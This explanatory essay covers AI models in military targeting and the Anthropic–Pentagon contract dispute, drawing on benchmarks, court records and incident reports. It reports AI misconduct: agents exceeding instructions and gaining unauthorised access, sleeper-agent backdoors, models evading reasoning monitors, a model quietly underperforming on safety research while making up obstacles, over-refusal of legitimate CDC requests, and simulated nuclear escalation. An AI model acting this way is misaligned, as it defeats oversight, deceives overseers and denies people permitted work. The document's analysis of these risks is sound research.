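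### How a system that is 99% accurate can be wrong half the time

Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles in a district, and 100 of them are missile launchers. It flags 95% of the launchers and 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which comes to 95 launchers and 99 other vehicles. If it attacked everything it flagged, about half of its attacks would be on the wrong vehicle, even though it had classified nearly 99% of the 10,000 correctly.

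The general formula is:

share of flagged objects that are wrong = f × (1 − p) ÷ [f × (1 − p) + s × p]

Here p is the proportion of objects that are targets, s is the proportion of targets the system recognises, and f is the proportion of other objects it wrongly flags as targets. The table keeps s at 95% and varies p and f.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Other objects wrongly flagged | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are wrong |
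|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 or 10 | about 100 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

The bottom row is closer to the situation of a ship under missile attack, where a large share of the fast objects on the radar are hostile. The row above it is closer to a city. The same software could be acceptable on the ship and indefensible in the city. Recognising all 100 launchers instead of 95 would hardly help in the city-like case, since 99 of the 199 flagged vehicles would still be false alarms. Engineers could raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer innocent vehicles, but it would then miss more launchers.

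An enemy can make these figures worse. If it sets out 200 inflatable launchers and the software identifies half of them as real, that adds 100 wrong targets to the 99. Striking a decoy wastes a missile, and if the decoy is beside a block of flats, the strike could also kill the people inside. The enemy might also disguise its real launchers as delivery lorries. Engineers could retrain the software to detect the disguised launchers, but it might then flag more real delivery lorries as launchers.

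A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would leave 90 launchers and only about one other vehicle. But if one vision system misidentifies a lorry as a launcher, a similar system probably will too, so the two do not provide independent checks. A person or a language model with other sources of information might provide one.

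### Deciding what to attack

A general language model can use more kinds of information than a vision system. It can consider a picture together with an intercepted call, a map of schools and the commander's orders. But it can also make up a fact or treat a false report as true.

The published results on target recognition alone are old. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, a January 2025 paper, tested general models on this task without special training. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 55 to 65 on one of its datasets. Developers have since replaced all three models.

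*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models, most of them small or no longer current, know the rules of war, using 519 multiple-choice questions on US military law and ethics. Average scores ran from 81% to 95%, where guessing among the three options would give about 33%. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what mainly constrains it. The correct option restates the rule of proportionality, but a commander would have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which the question does not ask. A few models also refused questions containing words such as "engage", which would be a different kind of unreliability in military use.

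*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tests models on decisions closer to real ones. In January and February 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating, nine models planned operations in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Where the law limited what it could recommend, it complied 92% of the time, and 94.5% when it reasoned step by step first. GPT-5.4 Pro complied 88.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Across all the models, disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The leading models' violations were mostly subtle misjudgements of proportionality, while the smallest models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their legal protection.

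The researchers also scored the plans from 0 to 1 for their choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of their own troops. Claude's average score was 0.84, but it fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of it with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. An enemy who can plant false reports would try to cause this kind of confident error.

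A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre, so it would have to carry a small one. The three small models in *WARBENCH* complied with the law only 31% to 38.5% of the time. When Li and colleagues compressed them to 4-bit precision to suit light hardware, compliance dropped to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Even after compression, the models met a five-second time limit in fewer than 15% of the scenarios.

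The test has serious limits as evidence about targeting. The scenarios are written descriptions, so the models never had to tell a launcher from a crane. No officers took the test for comparison. Three of the nine models also judged the answers, using checklists that military lawyers had written. In a check on 27 scenarios, judges using the checklists agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models may mean little, but the fall from 0.84 to 0.48 is too large to dismiss as judging error.

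### Simulated wars and nuclear crises

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had models play rival states through whole simulated conflicts instead of judging single cases. In 90 simulations, the models chose three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian object in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. Average expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

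Half of the options on the menu were strikes, and five options were civilian targets such as a refugee camp or a hospital. Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. The three models are now old, and because the menu identified each target, the study did not test whether models misidentify targets. It does show that models can choose an unlawful target even when told what it is, and that an armed force's choice of model can change the risk several times over.

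In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model chose any of the eight that involved a concession.

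These results don't measure how well a model selects targets. The models were choosing a national strategy in an invented crisis, and a model that escalates readily when playing a president might still identify trucks carefully. The game also rewarded winning, and no real lives were at stake.

In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Even so, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have given a badly mistaken idea of how it behaved in games with them. Targeting staff often work against deadlines, so a test without deadlines may mislead in the same way.

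### Agents that go beyond their instructions

A model with tools can fail even if it identifies everything correctly. Suppose a commander authorizes attacks on launchers in one district, and an agent controlling drones sees a launcher just outside it. An agent that treats the district boundary as an obstacle to its goal may attack, even though no lawyer or analyst has considered what is around the launcher.

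*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that this problem comes with the features that make such agents useful. Armed forces want agents that take initiative and interpret orders, but an agent that does so takes over part of the judgement a person was supposed to exercise. The paper concludes that armed forces are unlikely to be able to justify using agents built on language models in lethal settings for the foreseeable future. This conclusion assumes that lawful or ethical use requires human judgement suited to the context. Someone who cared only about results would want to know how often agents overstep.

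On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In October the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each published accounts of agents that had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping at it. These disclosures fit Amodei's claim, though they came months after his refusal and cannot have been his reason for it.

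These incidents do not provide a failure rate, because a count of incidents means little without the number of tasks that went well. The agents were also doing computer work, not controlling weapons. A weapon could have physical limits that software cannot override, such as too little fuel to leave the cleared area. But in many uses that interest armed forces, the agent would need access to other systems, and the limits on that access would be software.

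### Human error and faster progress

People misidentify targets too, so a commander could reasonably ask only that a machine make fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace. If such a machine existed, refusing to supply it could lead to more deaths. To test whether a model meets that standard, researchers would have to give people and models the same cases and evidence, which the studies above did not do for target selection. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that comparison also concerned strategy.

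Even if a model and a human analyst had the same error rate, the risks would differ, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A decoy that fools one drone may fool the whole swarm until engineers retrain the model. An analyst's bad habit affects only that analyst's files, and a colleague may notice it. But engineers who find a fault in a model can correct every copy at once, which no armed force can do with its officers.

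Rapid progress is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against Amodei's refusal, which was explicitly about today's systems. Developers have released stronger models since *WARBENCH*, and step-by-step reasoning raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in that test. A score from early 2026 is therefore not a reliable measure of what models can do in December. But a higher average may not remove the rare errors that matter most. Cutting the wrongly flagged share tenfold in the earlier example would still leave about ten attacks on innocent vehicles. Greater capability also does not guarantee that a model will follow instructions, since some of the agents in the 2026 incidents were among the most capable available.

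Anthropic did not publish a standard that a future model would have to meet for the company to lift its limit. A maximum rate of wrongly flagged objects under stated conditions, for example, would have let both sides see when the reason for the limit no longer applied. Without such a standard, a limit that Amodei presented as temporary could continue because nobody had agreed how to end it.

### What the Pentagon's tests can show

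The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new version of Claude themselves, so the Pentagon does not have to rely on a developer's claims about a model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. A deployed copy does not change by itself, so the results remain valid for that copy as long as the task and the surrounding software stay the same.

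This is a serious objection to the idea that only the developer can judge the model. But it does not show that Claude can choose targets, because the Pentagon bought it under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, and nothing in the order indicates that the tests covered that use. The government did not discuss its testing in the record it gave the court.

Tests for rare errors also have to be very large. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. To show with that confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one innocent vehicle in 1,000, they would need to test it on about 3,000 innocent vehicles without an error. Photographs of the same lorry from 3,000 angles would not count as independent trials. If testers suspected that the system performed differently in snow or smoke, they would need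 another 3,000 vehicles for each condition.

Even a test on that scale covers only the tricks the testers thought of. Directive 3000.09 rightly calls for tests against an adaptive enemy, but a real enemy will keep adapting after the weapon enters service. A language model may also behave differently if something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested. Exercises with live opponents and continued checks in the field can reduce these problems but cannot eliminate them.

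### Who is better placed to know

The developer knows how it trained the model and has seen it fail in many kinds of work, so it can often recognise an odd answer as part of a pattern. But it knows little about the sensors, the terrain or the enemy's decoys. The armed force knows those things and can test the model on classified images, but because it did not train the model, it may not know where to look for weaknesses.

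Neither the developer nor the military can work out the answer alone, because the base-rate formula uses figures from both. The developer may have a good idea of how often a model confuses similar objects, but only the military can estimate how many of the objects the weapon will encounter are targets, and how much harm a mistake would do. The developer also has a reason to err toward caution, because it shares the blame if a weapon it approves kills the wrong people and gets little credit if the weapon works. The Pentagon's January strategy favors speed, which makes it easier for its staff to accept a doubtful test result.

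The evidence from early 2026 supports Amodei's caution about letting a general model choose targets on land where civilians are present. Such a model performed much worse when reports conflicted, and neither side had published a test of this task. The case for caution is much weaker where almost everything in view is hostile and uncrewed, as in missile defence. A proper test of the cases in between would need the developer's engineers, the Pentagon's classified images and a group of officers judging the same targets.

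## How a developer can restrict military use of its models

A developer that doubts its model's ability to choose targets can prohibit that use in the contract, train the model to refuse, run software that blocks such requests, keep the model on computers it controls, or stop supplying it. Anthropic relied mostly on the contract for the military version of Claude, but a contract cannot interrupt an attack.

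### A contract limit without a lock

In its August order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. If an officer linked Claude to a group of drones and let it pick trucks to attack, the contract would not stop the program from running, and Anthropic would not know, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. If someone told the company afterwards, it could protest, sue or end the agreement, but the drones would already have hit the trucks, and a court would have trouble hearing evidence about a classified operation.

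Anthropic states in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the appeals court in Washington, that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". Its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change a running model, and its engineers with security clearances get access only with the Pentagon's permission and supervision. Anthropic also offered a contract clause disclaiming any veto over operations.

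This is one party's account, but Judge Lin found that the government had not rebutted the evidence that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model. In a declaration to her court on 17 March, Michael repeated his warning that the company might interfere with Claude during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. In the other lawsuit, however, he listed ways he thought Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery.

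A limit can change what people do even if no technical measure enforces it. A contractor's lawyers would read it before their company connected Claude to the drones, and an engineer told to build the connection could object. The Pentagon probably would not have fought so hard to remove a clause that it expected its staff to ignore. A customer can also read such a limit before signing and choose another supplier.

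### Refusals and values trained into the model

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. According to the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic has disabled Claude's ability to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. In this kind of training, a model typically drafts several answers and judges which best fits the principles. The model is then adjusted to make similar answers more likely.

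These values are stored in the same billions of numbers as the model's grammar and factual knowledge, so a Pentagon engineer has no list of rules to inspect or delete. The published constitution describes the values Anthropic wanted, which may differ from those the training produced. A customer can find out how the model behaves only by trying requests, and it learns little about the requests it has not tried. Both parties to a contract, by contrast, can read its terms, although their lawyers may disagree about what those terms mean.

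A trained refusal takes effect immediately, wherever the model runs and even if the developer isn't monitoring its use. But it depends on what the model can tell from the prompt. If a program sends Claude images of 200 vehicles to rank by how closely they resemble a launcher, Claude may not be able to tell whether the list will go to an officer or directly to armed drones. It might therefore contribute to an autonomous attack because the request looks like image sorting. It might also refuse a lawful intelligence task because the report it is given describes a killing.

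The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ran into such refusals in 2025, when the commercial Claude turned down some of its prompts. Presumably a disease researcher's questions can resemble those of someone making a weapon. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

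The appeals court gave more weight to refusals of this kind. It noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Even an honest mistake leaves an officer without an answer that may be needed within a minute. Still, the CDC was using a model made for the general public, while the Pentagon had Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to handle classified material that the commercial version might refuse. The episode is therefore better evidence about choosing the wrong version than about Claude Gov.

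### New versions and the fear of tampering

Anthropic can update a deployed copy of Claude only by supplying a newly trained model, not by patching it as a software company patches an operating system. The new model goes through the same tests as the last one. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that their concern was the next version, which Anthropic might have "poisoned" before delivery.

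The Pentagon could avoid that risk by keeping the copy it has, but that copy would become outdated. The appeals court wrote that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Each new version the Pentagon accepts gives the developer another chance to change how the model behaves.

Testing might not reveal a deliberate change to a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the largest models. A tester who never tried 2024 would have missed the flaws. A hostile developer could in principle hide a similar trigger in a military model, such as a country's name.

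However, every developer of such models has this power, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic would still have had the power if it had agreed to "all lawful uses". The Pentagon's case therefore depended on Anthropic being more likely than its rivals to misuse that power, and the main evidence was that the company had argued openly about its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade group's commentary, objects to treating openly stated licence terms as tampering.

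An unintended change in the model's behaviour is more likely than sabotage. Anthropic might revise its constitution for reasons unrelated to war, and the next military version might then refuse a slightly different set of requests. A contract could require Anthropic to give notice of changes to the training and to keep the old version available until the Pentagon had compared the two.

### When a model quietly does worse

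Training can affect how a model does a task without making it refuse. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra had done some safety research badly without disclosing it. Staff had noticed the model dropping solutions that worked and making up obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

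The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI conceded that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring. Its monitors missed most of the cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI's comparison covered coding tasks, not targeting, so it can't be used to estimate how Astra would perform in Maven. It also isn't an example of a developer sabotaging a customer, since nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the gap. But training a model to avoid harm could plausibly make it reluctant to choose people to attack, and if it quietly underperformed as a result, that would be worse than a refusal. An officer can turn to another tool after a refusal, but may not be able to tell a careless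 analysis of a truck from a careful one.

The finding also weakens the Pentagon's argument that the danger came from Anthropic's terms, because OpenAI's model developed the problem even though OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

The Pentagon could test for the same effect by giving a model identical pictures under two descriptions, such as a traffic survey and a strike list. Testers would need about 490 independent pictures under each description to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level.

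### Monitoring, and control over where the model runs

A developer can also run a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or replies and scores how likely they are to break the rules. If the score is high enough, the classifier can block the exchange or alert a person. Commercial Claude's safeguards sometimes intervene in this way. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

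OpenAI kept more control. It published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. In it, the company says it will supply its models only through the cloud and run its own safety software, including classifiers it can update. Its engineers with security clearances will assist the government. OpenAI argues that this arrangement protects its limits better than a usage policy can.

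The arrangement would give OpenAI a practical power to block requests, which Anthropic lacked over Claude Gov. If OpenAI's classifier misclassified a lawful request as forbidden, it could block the request during an operation, which is what officials said they feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted this because OpenAI conceded the legal point, or because it expected the classifiers to block very little. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because he headed a rival company that had just lost the business.

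Monitors can also miss things. OpenAI reported in its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor.

OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require running them on the weapon itself. That is true for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could pick out trucks in live video and send their coordinates to drones that still had a link, with nobody approving the targets. Keeping the model in the cloud would not prevent this, so the developer would need a classifier or a contract term.

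### Exceptions by telephone

Michael and Anthropic still disagree about whether the company expected a phone call before it would allow an exception. In his account in Pirate Wires, Michael asked about a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to act, too little time for a human to respond. He said Anthropic's side replied that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens", and he said 20 people in the room could confirm it. Anthropic's spokesman told Albergotti (2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*) that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

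The two sides agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence. Michael himself has said, according to SecurityWeek, that the company offered exceptions for a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. The dispute is over whether each use would have needed a call.

Michael objected to the whole method, saying he could not predict everything the Pentagon might use AI for over the next 20 years. In an email quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he also told Amodei that the Pentagon does not divide weapons into defensive and offensive ones, a distinction that an exception for defence depends on. He had a point, since the radar and software that guide an interceptor can often also guide an attack.

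With Claude Gov, though, a telephone call could only have given legal permission. It would not have changed whether the deployed copy helped shoot down the missiles, because Anthropic could not have altered that copy in 90 seconds, or at all. An officer who went ahead without calling would have risked a contract dispute, and few would let a city be hit to avoid one. A call could make a practical difference with a system like OpenAI's, where the developer runs the software that might block the request.

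A general emergency clause would avoid most of the difficulty. It could let a commander exceed any limit to stop an attack under way and require a report to the developer afterwards. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an attack under way.

### What the companies' terms add to the law

A limit is stricter than "any lawful use" only if it forbids something the law allows. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare does, because Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field autonomous weapons after review. Its limit on domestic surveillance does too, because, as Amodei pointed out to Michael, US law permits some domestic surveillance. Amodei also complained to him that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

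**OpenAI** dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. It now says that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but its published contract wording is much narrower. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but bars it from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Directive does not always require a person to approve each target, so the clause would not forbid using the system to direct a weapon that the reviewers had approved without that step.

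OpenAI says the contract applies the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to them could not loosen the contract's limits. For weapons, this would preserve the testing rules in the 2023 Directive, but it would not ban autonomous weapons, because the Directive does not ban them.

The surveillance terms are stronger. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. US agencies have bought such data without warrants for years, so the addition bans a practice they have treated as lawful. But the new text begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so government lawyers could argue that it forbids only what those laws already forbid. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

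According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, critics asked why the Pentagon would accept terms from OpenAI that it had just refused from Anthropic. The Pentagon may have accepted the terms on weapons because their wording required it to give up very little.

**Google** once had a firm limit on military use and now has almost none. In 2018, after employees protested over Project Maven, it published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. The new principles refer to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, most of which already bind governments.

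By late February 2026, officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to let their models be used for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. According to that report, the agreement says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. It also gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The word "appropriate" repeats the Directive's flexible standard, and the filter requirement lets the government ask Google to loosen its technical limits.

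**xAI** accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems before OpenAI did, with no publicly known exception for weapons or surveillance. **Microsoft** has supported military work for years. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2019 that it would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In May 2026, it and other companies agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". Microsoft's general terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

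Meta has published the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them. Its licence forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company exempted US national security agencies and their contractors, and later those of several allies. Also in November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it could not take the model back.

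| Developer | Beyond the law on autonomous weapons? | Beyond the law on surveillance? | Technical hold over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | None over a deployed copy of Claude Gov |
| OpenAI | Hardly | Probably, on bought data about Americans | Says it runs the model's safety software |
| Google | Hardly, on the reported terms | Hardly, on the reported terms | Reportedly must adjust filters on request |
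| xAI | No known limit | No known limit | Not public |
| Microsoft | No known limit | Yes, if its general terms apply | Can disable services in its own cloud |
| Meta (Llama) | Not for US forces | Not for US forces | None over a downloaded copy |

### Withdrawing the service

A developer that hosts its model can end a customer's access to it. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue when it stopped providing Claude to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies. If a customer holds its own copy of a model, the developer can do little more than stop supplying new versions and supporting the old one.

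The best-known wartime case involves Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukrainian forces relied on heavily after Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally stated that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage there.

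Musk replied that coverage near Crimea had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, because SpaceX would have become "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. By this account, Musk did not cut off coverage, but the Ukrainian planners had sent out boats that depended on it without knowing where it ended. The refusal did not protect the fleet for long, since Ukrainian sea drones attacked it at Sevastopol in late October.

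A second episode, if it happened, was an actual withdrawal of service. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. According to the report, soldiers lost communications and drones lost their links. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Michael's fear of a supplier interfering mid-operation fits this account much better than anything Anthropic could have done to Claude Gov, because Starlink's operator runs the satellites and can change coverage at any time.

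In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. A contract can state where a service must work and how much notice the supplier must give before ending it, but the supplier is still physically able to switch the service off. A commander who depends on the service therefore also needs a second means of communication.

Microsoft's withdrawal was narrower and slower. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some of their sources said the recordings had been used to help choose bombing targets in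 Gaza.

After the report, Microsoft opened another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not read the customer's data. Other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work, continued.

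Microsoft could enforce its ban on mass surveillance because the data was stored in its own cloud, but it needed journalists to uncover the surveillance. Their August report also gave the unit warning. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days, and sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but may have done little to limit it.

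A customer can negotiate a contract that bars a company from withdrawing its service. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021, forbids the companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel breaches their terms of service. The Pentagon had less need of such a clause for Claude. If Anthropic had tried to withdraw the model during the war with Iran, Maven could have kept using its existing copy unless the company hosting that copy also agreed to shut it down.

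## The argument that commanders should decide

Hegseth and Michael would have objected to Anthropic's usage policy even if no supplier could cut off a model. They argue that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces through officers subject to military law, and that a company that limits those officers' lawful actions puts itself above them. They add that the law already forbids what an army must not do, that some attacks come too fast for anyone to ask permission, and that no army could fight if each supplier attached its own conditions. They conclude that the chain of command should decide whether a machine may select and engage a target.

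Some people who opposed the punishment of Anthropic accept parts of this case, and the parts differ a good deal in strength.

### Officials who answer to voters

Hegseth wrote in a post on 27 February that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced the post in its order. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. As O'Neill (2026) summarised it in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, AFPI argued that decisions about fighting wars must stay with constitutionally accountable officials. It also argued that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the country's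 future cannot then choose when the country may use its technology to defend itself.

The foreign policy scholar Amy Zegart worried in a post about a company "elected by nobody" that has its own agenda and investors and customers around the world. The economist David Henderson quotes and disputes her post in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?* Zegart's point has some force. A court martial can try an officer, Congress can question the secretary of defense, and voters can turn against a president's party, but none of them can remove Amodei.

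But the executive is only one part of democratic control. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. The Pentagon wrote the main rules on autonomous weapons itself, and its own officials interpret them, grant the approvals and can waive the review. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the supply chain designation "a brazen abuse of power" but argues that the people and their elected representatives should set the limits, not a company's boardroom. So even if Hegseth is right about unelected executives, it doesn't follow that commanders should have the last word.

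Michael's answer, that Congress had not set such limits, is fair. He said he would welcome it if Congress wanted to act. Until it does, somebody has to decide how US forces fight, and under the Constitution the president commands them. This supports the commander's authority over weapons the Pentagon already has, but doesn't settle whether a supplier must sell it one.

Accountability also works less well in practice than the argument assumes. The Pentagon disciplined nobody after the 2021 Kabul strike killed ten civilians. Almost eight months after missiles hit the Minab school, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Voters cannot judge decisions they don't know about, but a developer could not inform them any better, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model.

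In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson makes a blunter argument that does not depend on democracy. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate a company with that much power that insists on its independence. He concedes that today's models are nowhere near that powerful. His argument is plausible as a prediction of how governments behave, but it is a poor guide to who ought to decide, since the same reasoning would entitle a dictatorship to seize the technology too.

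Wiblin, a podcast host who has responded to Thompson and to the charge that Anthropic acted undemocratically, argues that people may weigh a fair process against the result it would produce. That is reasonable for an outsider judging the quarrel, but it is less useful to an officer, who needs to know whose instruction to follow when process and result conflict.

### Whether a limit on use is a veto

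Joel Thayer of AFPI gives the most careful version of the veto claim. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a company is free to criticise the government or turn down its contracts, but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once the armed forces have come to rely on its product. Leamer, who heads an AI advocacy group, drew a comparison with Ford in The Washington Times (2026), writing that the company built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant in Michigan during the Second World War and never asked to review the target lists.

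Anthropic did not ask to review target lists. Henderson replies that the company was only stating its own limits, and that the Pentagon was free to find another supplier and soon did. He compares Anthropic to someone who declines to join the army for fear of how it might use him. That person is unelected, but nobody calls his refusal a veto over national defence. The limits were also already known. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, a former member of the Trump administration recalled that the administration had expanded Anthropic's contract in the summer of 2025 and kept the same restrictions. On this view, the restrictions were conditions of sale because the buyer had read them before signing.

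A truck manufacturer's load limit might be a better comparison than Ford's bombers. The manufacturer knows more than any general about what the truck can safely carry, but an officer may exceed the limit in an emergency and take responsibility for the result. Anthropic's clause went further than such a warning because it prohibited the use.

The Pentagon's best reply is that a buyer that could have walked away on the day it signed cannot easily do so once its staff have built their work around the product. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and missed the deadline. In the meantime, the two sides could disagree during an operation about what "lethal autonomous warfare" covered. Michael said on a podcast that he had imagined "some refusal" in the next fight leaving American troops at risk, and that the Pentagon's leaders had been alarmed to find how much they depended on one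 supplier (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

They also had in mind Google's earlier withdrawal from Project Maven. Wildeford writes in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that when Google left, analysts who had been promised help with an overwhelming quantity of drone footage went without it, and programmes that had taken months to set up had to start again. Google's departure disrupted this work even though no one at the company had vetoed an operation.

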